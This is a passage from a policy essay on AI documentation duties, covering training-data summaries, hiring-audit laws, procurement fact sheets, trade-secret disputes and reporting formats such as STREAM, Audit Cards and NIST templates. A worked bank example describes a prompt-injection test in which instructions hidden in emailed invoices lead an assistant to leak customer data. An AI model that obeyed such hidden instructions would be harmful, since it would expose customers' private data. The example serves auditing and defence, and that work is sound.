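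The impact gap remains even when a summary is accurate, because people might not change their behaviour after reading it. If every good chatbot was trained on copyrighted books, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Companies may also respond in ways lawmakers did not intend. When US law began to require sesame on allergy labels, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much sesame than too little. Google's "may include" wording is similar, because it protects the company but a rights holder learns nothing from it about a particular work.

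European law addresses some of these gaps with a fixed template for public summaries of training data, an enforcer and large fines. According to PYMNTS, a news site that covers technology and payments, the template requires developers to list the public datasets they used and the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), written in March, seven months after the duty began, found only a handful of summaries and none from a major developer.

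The results were better once the Commission could issue fines. Five days after it gained that power, AIAL, a research laboratory in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL gave the summaries an average of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Despite the template, no developer had listed the websites it scraped. Most named Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, without giving the version, so readers could not tell which pages the archive contained when the developer used it.

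Some summaries were also hard to find. The researchers came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page rather than with its model documentation. They accuse developers of "box-ticking", but a summary could equally end up on the wrong page because the legal department did not talk to the people who write system cards. Missing domain names are less likely to be an accident, because the template has a field for them.

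The AI Office can order a company to complete the template. But according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, it will not check whether a developer used a particular work, and copyright holders must prove their own cases in court. The novelist would still have to do most of the searching to find out whether a developer used her book.

### New York City's hiring law

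New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, solves several of these problems. It applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The main result is an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Anyone can read this number, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires employers to publish their ratio but not to reach a particular one.

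*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Not every missing audit is a violation, since many employers may not use such software. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 has good reason to decide that its tool does not, because the published figure could be used in a discrimination lawsuit.

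The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to find offenders. The New York State Comptroller called this enforcement ineffective in a December 2025 audit. The department had received two complaints, and three-quarters of the auditors' calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached it. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one that was not complying, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

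The auditors could find what they needed on a company's public website because they knew what to look for. Even a short, standard document was of little use unless someone competent looked for it and read it. Job applicants are poorly placed to do this, because someone who was never told that an employer used the software would not know there was anything to complain about.

### Forms that vendors and officials fill in

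Public bodies that buy AI have more leverage than job applicants, since they can buy elsewhere. Many US cities ask vendors to complete the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which has 23 open questions. The coalition is a group of state and local governments and has no connection to the research organisation GovAI. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026).

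Vendors explained the purpose of their products fairly well, but 22 of the 39 sheets received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images". Although the form asked for performance levels, 21 sheets gave no results, including 18 that mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. One of the few numbers reported was a 70 to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report, which may be useful to a buyer but does not show whether the reports were correct.

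The interviews help explain this. The coalition publishes the sheets in a searchable register, and vendors saw them as a chance to attract customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Because customers and competitors can both read the sheets, vendors have reason not to admit weaknesses in them. Officials wanted evidence for deciding whether a system was safe to buy, although some cared more about what it did than how it worked. The coalition mostly checks whether the vendor has answered every question, so a vague answer passes.

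Vendors fill in these sheets voluntarily, and the 39 may not represent the hundreds of others. A city can also ask follow-up questions, and Kuehnert and colleagues think the sheets are more useful for starting that conversation than for deciding on a purchase. One official described a vendor that answered more openly because it trusted the city not to use the form as a "gotcha". A regulator that can fine the vendor would find it harder to get such open answers.

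Governments leave gaps in their own documents too. In November 2025, Canada published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the system's data. Most also did not explain how staff learned to use the system or when an official could overrule it. The entry for a tool that checks identity documents says it works "when certain criteria are met" but does not give the criteria.

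The officials who wrote these entries had no competitors and no product to sell, so commercial motives cannot account for every vague disclosure. The register's format may explain more, because it has columns for a system's name, capabilities, data sources, developer and results, but none for the mistakes it makes. Das and colleagues studied only the register, not how people use the systems. Some of the missing information may be in the separate impact assessments that Canada requires for automated decisions, but a citizen would have to know that these exist to look for it there.

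### The trade-secret defence

Companies often answer demands for more detail by saying that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In US law, a trade secret is information that a company has kept confidential and that is valuable because competitors do not have it. A trade secret can be property, so a company can argue that a law requiring it to publish one takes its property without compensation.

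xAI brought this argument against AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the claim too abstract. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI put its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision ten days later.

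*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), written before the ruling, explains why the trade-secret argument is weak against a general summary. A developer that has invented a better way to filter its data can disclose that it filters the data, which is hardly a secret, without revealing how. States can also make disclosure a condition of selling a product, as California does with the chemicals in cleaning products. xAI has a better case for models released before the law existed, because AB 2013 reaches back to 2022 and a company cannot withdraw a past release to avoid the condition.

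The defence would be stronger against the more detailed disclosures that the novelist needs. But a stronger case against publication is also a stronger reason to let a regulator read the material in private. The EU requires its officials to keep such information confidential, so a developer has little excuse for withholding it from them. Courts and regulators in other fields routinely handle secrets this way. The public would still have to trust the officials, as it has to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

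California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. SB 53 requires a developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the original for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing, but the developer initially decides what counts as a secret, and nobody has to check the published version against the original before it is released.

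### Whether paperwork favours large firms

Another objection is that documentation duties protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Writing a technical file takes much the same work whether a company has ten customers or ten million. If the file costs €200,000, that is 10% of annual revenue for a firm earning €2 million, but 0.002% for one earning €10 billion. Small firms might leave the market, and the large ones could then document whatever they liked while facing less competition. Shen and colleagues also warn against overburdening small companies without changing the behaviour of large ones.

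Lawmakers have partly eased the burden on smaller companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the EU offers small providers of high-risk systems a simpler documentation form. AB 2013 has no such threshold, though a company could comply with a page or two.

The early evidence from Europe does not fit the objection well. The March 2026 study found that three of the few developers to publish a training-data summary were small organisations. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an AI Office official said in the same month that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones were hesitant to share information. Cost cannot have stopped OpenAI or Google from filling in a template. Large developers may have had more to lose from revealing their data, especially in copyright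 cases. The three small organisations were not typical, though, because they already made a point of being open about data. A training-data summary is also much shorter than the file for a high-risk system.

A small company that builds on someone else's model may not have the information it is supposed to document. Several vendors in the fact-sheet study passed questions on to the outside companies whose technology they used. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell such customers what the model can do, how to integrate it and where its training data came from. Without that information, a small firm's own staff could not complete its technical file.

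## Documentation formats that auditors can use

Most laws on AI documentation list the topics a developer must cover but let the developer decide how to arrange them. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed formats that would put the same kind of fact in the same place in every document, as the Common Technical Document does for drug applications. Hardly any of these formats have been properly tested with the auditors and officials who would read the documents.

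### From model cards to 37 proposals

Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet, a counterpart for data to the 2019 model card. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how people collected and labelled it, and which uses to avoid. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) counted 37 proposed ways to document AI data, models, systems or processes in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. They also reviewed 21 empirical studies, which gave mixed support to the idea that documentation improves how organisations manage AI.

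The report describes several trade-offs. A standard form makes systems easier to compare, but it may have no space for a particular system's most important risk. A single document is easier to keep up to date than several, but a technical report of more than 50 pages, such as OpenAI's on GPT-4, suits few readers other than researchers. More detail gives readers more of what they need but can overwhelm them. Winecoff and Bogen advise each organisation to work out who its readers are and design for them. This advice is less helpful to a regulator comparing ten developers, because each could sensibly choose a different format.

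### STREAM and the single document

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for one kind of test, a set of questions that measures whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would raise or remove concern, and a sample question |
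| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who graded the answers, and how anyone checked the grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and what testers did to get the model's best performance |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense |
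| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it |

A report gets one point for each criterion it meets in full and half a point for meeting the minimum. All the information has to be in the report itself. For example, a developer gets no credit for human experts' scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test. A developer can withhold details that might help an attacker if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

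STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test if the report describes it well enough for readers to notice the faults.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, but they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met, fully or partly, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

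Their example from the o3 report is a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, the same as an earlier model, o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required both models to pick out every correct answer, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so nothing suggests concealment. But a reader who did not realise that the easier version might have reached its limit would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

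### Audit Cards and the evaluator's circumstances

A complete account of a test can still leave out who paid for it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that evaluators also report the circumstances in which they worked. An audit card covers six things:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and what would make the results out of date
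- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- who selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

For each of these, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They can include this in an existing report.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. None of the reports included an explanation of what would make its results out of date, and readers of most of them could not tell how long the evaluators had access to the model. As with STREAM, the scores are for candour, so an evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work and explains why gets full marks for that item.

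### A score out of 100

The scoring system that Mamirov and colleagues used on 50 models gives the most weight to safety. Safety tests are worth 25 of the 100 points, and critical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons are worth 20. Training data and general details of the model are worth 15 each, and the remaining 25 points cover intended use, inputs and outputs, hardware and energy, and risk mitigation.

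Software searches public sources for each topic, then three language models independently label the topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority deciding the label. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to repeat it every week.

The weights within each section are harder to defend. A developer can earn one point for reporting the results of red-teaming, even if it spent months attacking its own model, and four for describing the model's architecture. Mamirov and colleagues explain in general terms why safety should count for more, but not why each topic has the weight it does.

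### NIST's eight fields

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a more general format. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, divides a model's documentation into eight fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. The draft requires only the identity field, recommends the governance field and makes the other six optional, so a document that identifies the model but gives no test results would conform to the basic template.

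The draft also includes a default profile, a more detailed version of the template with subfields. This profile recommends that developers report an evaluation, but leaves measures of uncertainty and third-party tests optional. Anyone can write a stricter profile. A health regulator, for instance, could require third-party tests for models that read X-rays. Profiles may be the most useful part of the draft for overseers because they can raise the basic requirements but not lower them.

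Some of the draft's smaller rules would also save readers time. Developers must put each kind of information they include, or a reference to it, in the matching field and keep irrelevant material out of that field. Under the default profile, each version of the document needs its own identifier, which would help readers tell which of several revised risk reports is current. The draft also suggests different versions for different audiences, although these take more work to maintain.

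The template covers only the model, not the filters and other software around it in a product. NIST judged whole-system documentation less mature and left it for later. CDT had asked for clearer guidance on systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The omission is serious for an auditor because a developer may rely on a filter outside the model to block dangerous answers.

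NIST's proposed standard would be voluntary and would apply only to documents intended for the public. ANSI (2026), which coordinates private standards in the United States, reported that NIST would accept comments until 16 September and later submit a final draft to a standards organisation. NIST's *Outline* for a companion standard covers testing itself.

### Records that software can read

The NIST draft recommends that developers publish a machine-readable version of their documentation as well as one for people. If each fact is in a labelled field, such as "model version: 4.2", a simple program could search 5,000 records and list every test that a developer ran on a version other than the one it released.

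Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built such a system from existing public data, with more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models. It traces each score to a particular test, subset of questions and scoring rule, because two scores labelled "MATH" may come from different sets of problems. Readers can view the same record in a research view, which lists the missing settings, or a summary view, which has a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

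In the system, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of model and test. For these, developers had supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders had supplied about 17%. Developers may have published some of the missing settings in documents that the system had not collected, but an overseer would have to find them.

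### Trials so far

| Format | Who has tried it or commented on it | Trial with regulators or auditors doing their own work |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 23 experts, some from government, commented on drafts, and five people scored two reports with a near-final version | None reported |
| Audit Cards | The designers scored 20 reports and interviewed ten experts, some from government bodies | None reported |
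| Mamirov and colleagues' scoring system | Language models scored 50 models, with no reported check against human scorers | None reported |
| NIST draft | Members of the public could comment, and NIST has invited organisations to run pilots | None reported |
| Evaluation Cards | 12 people in technical and policy roles gave interviews, and their comments were mostly positive | None yet, but the designers plan a systematic usability study |

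Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. So a format that technical evaluators like may be no use to officials. Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving one group of officials a set of test results in ordinary prose and another group the same results in the new format, then measuring how many in each group found a planted flaw within an hour.

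### One vague sentence as a record

Suppose a bank is considering an AI assistant that answers customers' emails. The developer's system card states: "In extensive testing, the assistant reliably resisted attempts to extract customer data, with failures well below our threshold." An auditor can do almost nothing with this sentence. As a structured record, the same test might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Audit question |
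|---|---|---|
| Claim | An email with hidden instructions makes the assistant reveal another customer's data less than 1% of the time | What exactly does the developer claim? |
| Threshold | 1% overall, set eight days before the test | Did the developer choose the limit before seeing the result? |
| Test conditions | Version 4.2, email filter on; 1,000 emails in English, 50 for each of 20 kinds of attack, one attempt each | Is this the product the bank would use? |
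| Tester | The developer's own security team | Did the tester have an interest in the result? |
| Result | 4 leaks in 1,000 emails, or 0.4% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.02%) | How certain is it that the rate is below 1%? |
| Contrary evidence | All 4 leaks came from instructions hidden in attached invoices (4 of 50, or 8%) | Where is the assistant weakest? |
| Known gaps | No other languages, no repeated attempts, no test with the filter off | What did nobody test? |
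| Raw data | Folder 17, with all 1,000 emails and replies and the 4 leaks marked | Where can the auditor check this? |

The claim "well below our threshold" now looks doubtful, because the interval extends slightly above 1%. The threshold also applied only to the average, which hides the weakness to invoices. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a record for AI used in high-stakes fields, gives a real example of this problem. The system it describes averaged 0.92 but would have failed a 0.80 minimum on two individual measures. The card also records that the researchers had not set any minimum scores in advance.

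A thief who discovered the weakness would send more than one invoice. If each has an 8% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

The record also saves the auditor time. At three minutes each, reading all 1,000 exchanges would take 50 hours, while reading the four leaks would take 12 minutes. The developer already has most of the information and can write it down quickly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes reporting rules for academic papers that test AI. It estimates that the core items, which include the exact model version and whether a reasoning mode was on, would add about two sentences to a paper.

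But the auditor still cannot tell whether the developer ran the test three times and reported the best result, whether the 1,000 emails resemble what criminals send, or whether a 1% limit is strict enough for a bank. The auditor must also trust the developer about when it set the threshold, unless the developer registered the threshold with someone else beforehand. Reuel and colleagues' system has a field for a link to such a registration, but none of its 635 tests includes a link.

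The raw data would let the auditor check whether the testers missed any leaks, but this requires rereading many replies. If the auditor rereads a random 100 of the 996 replies the testers judged safe and finds no leaks, nearly 3% of the 996 could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level, which is several times the rate the developer reported.

### A signed page, a record and the logs

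The developer could present the email test in three layers. A one-page summary, signed by a senior executive, would give the overall leak rate and the 8% rate for invoices. The structured record would come next, followed by the 1,000 exchanges. The bank's directors might read only the summary, while the auditor could go from it to the more detailed layers, as FDA reviewers do from a drug's clinical overview.

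An executive who signed the page would be responsible for what it leaves out, and so would have a reason to ask what the staff knew. The developer could not leave the page to someone uninformed, which is how the drafter of Cruise's first crash report described himself.

An auditor can check the summary against the contrary-evidence field in a few minutes. If the developer had left the invoices out of both, the auditor would have to find the problem in the logs. An overseer therefore needs access to all three layers, even if the public sees only the summary. The EU's Model Documentation Form already marks which items each kind of reader may see.

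Another solution is to write a separate report for each audience. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that investors, governments, campaigners and AI researchers need different information because they make different decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has published its own draft recommendations on disclosure and is one of Allison-Hope's clients. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could influence the reader's decision. The word "obscuring" would be useful in an AI documentation law because burying an important fact would then be a fault, even if the file included it.

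Separate reports can become inconsistent, however. A developer might correct the leak rate in its report to the regulator but not in the one for customers. Reuel and colleagues reduce this risk by producing both of their views from one record. Their summary view still simplifies a great deal, so an official who relies on it should be able to open the full record behind any sentence.

### Box-ticking, gaming and false comparisons

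Critics of standard forms expect developers to fill in every box and reveal nothing. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, it asks whether the people who wrote the test questions had experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than how the developer created the test. Specific questions make evasive replies easier to spot, but not false ones, and they only help if someone reads the form.

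Scores give developers an added incentive to write for the scorer. Mamirov and colleagues accept that developers might concentrate on the topics with the most points and neglect the rest. They reply that their system rewards substance over a mere mention, and that comparisons with other developers and over time would expose selective disclosure. This is only partly convincing, because the language models judge how detailed the text is, and padding can look detailed. A developer could also run the same cheap scoring process on its drafts until the score improved. Reuel and colleagues give no grades or rankings, so developers have less to game, but busy officials also get less help.

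A common format can also make two results look more comparable than they are. If o3's virology scores of 59% and 44% both appeared under the label "virology test", a reader might think the model had become worse. In the data behind Evaluation Cards, more than one organisation had reported the same measurement for the same model in 181 cases. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than the designers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not take into account. A format can reduce the danger by showing the test conditions beside each score.

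### Registers that do not add up

Organisations that keep government registers of AI systems each design their own form, so the registers record different information. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the registers' columns into 23 common topics. Nearly all the registers gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, but only two had a place for risks, and only the US register had a place to explain how to appeal against a decision.

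Registers that covered more topics did not always have more complete records. The US register covered 21 of the 23 topics, and its records were 54.9% complete on average. Argentina's covered five and was 100% complete. A regulator who ranked registers by completeness would put Argentina's first, though it contains far less information.

Different registers for the same country also listed mostly different systems. The Dutch national register had 1,507 entries and a European one had 168 for the Netherlands, but the researchers could match only nine. They may have missed some matches because the registers used different names and sometimes counted different things. Anyone who added the two lists would count some systems twice without knowing how many.

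Das and Guha suggest that all registers share a small set of core fields, including an identifier for each system, with optional modules for subjects such as risk and appeals. They also want registers to show whether nobody asked a question or an official left it blank. This would also help AI auditors, since an empty field for failed tests could mean that no tests failed or that the developer did not answer.

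### AI that reads the documents

A language model could read a developer's entire file overnight and list every place where the safeguards in a test differ from those in the finished product. A person might need weeks to do this, and might not think to compare them.

But the list could contain the kinds of errors FDA staff reported in Elsa, or leave something out. Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. If each of three models wrongly labels 10% of items, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If confident wording tends to cause the same errors in all three, the vote may be hardly better than a single model.

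Structured records would reduce the need for this kind of reading. An ordinary program can compare two version numbers without interpreting prose, and it gives the same answer every time. The auditor could then use a language model for questions that do not fit into fields, such as whether the known gaps undermine the claim.

### Compliance text by the hundred

AI assistants can produce plausible compliance documents with almost no effort. NIST has already had to consider this when seeking comments on its documentation draft. It asked commenters who used AI assistants to disclose it, and encouraged comments that an AI assistant could not easily supply.

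The best-known recent case of alleged mass production involves Delve, an American start-up that sold automated compliance services. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company protects its data. In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers calling itself DeepDelver published *Delve*, an investigation based on a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. In *Delve*, the group also accused the company of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and using audit firms that approved them without proper checks.

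Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reported. Templates could explain identical descriptions of how an audit works, but not the more serious allegation that somebody wrote the conclusions before the auditor had looked at any evidence. If that allegation is true, the deception was deliberate, but the evidence comes from anonymous accusers.

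A customer who received one of these reports was unlikely to notice the problem, because it showed only when someone compared hundreds of them. If the reports were flawed, the companies that relied on them may also face legal consequences, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Those companies had paid for a report partly so that their own clients would not have to investigate them.

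Inc. describes Delve's service as AI-powered, but near-identical reports suggest copying, which does not require a language model. A model would make this kind of fraud harder to detect because it could word each of the 494 reports differently, leaving no repeated paragraphs for software to find.

Auditors will therefore have to rely less on how a document reads and more on evidence that the developer did not write. Raw logs help, though a dishonest developer could fabricate those too. A fresh test is harder to fake if the auditor runs it on the product customers use. The bank's auditor could spend an afternoon writing 20 new emails with instructions hidden in attached invoices and sending them to the assistant. If the leak rate for such emails is 8%, the test has an 81% chance of producing at least one leak, even if the developer never mentioned invoices in its documents.
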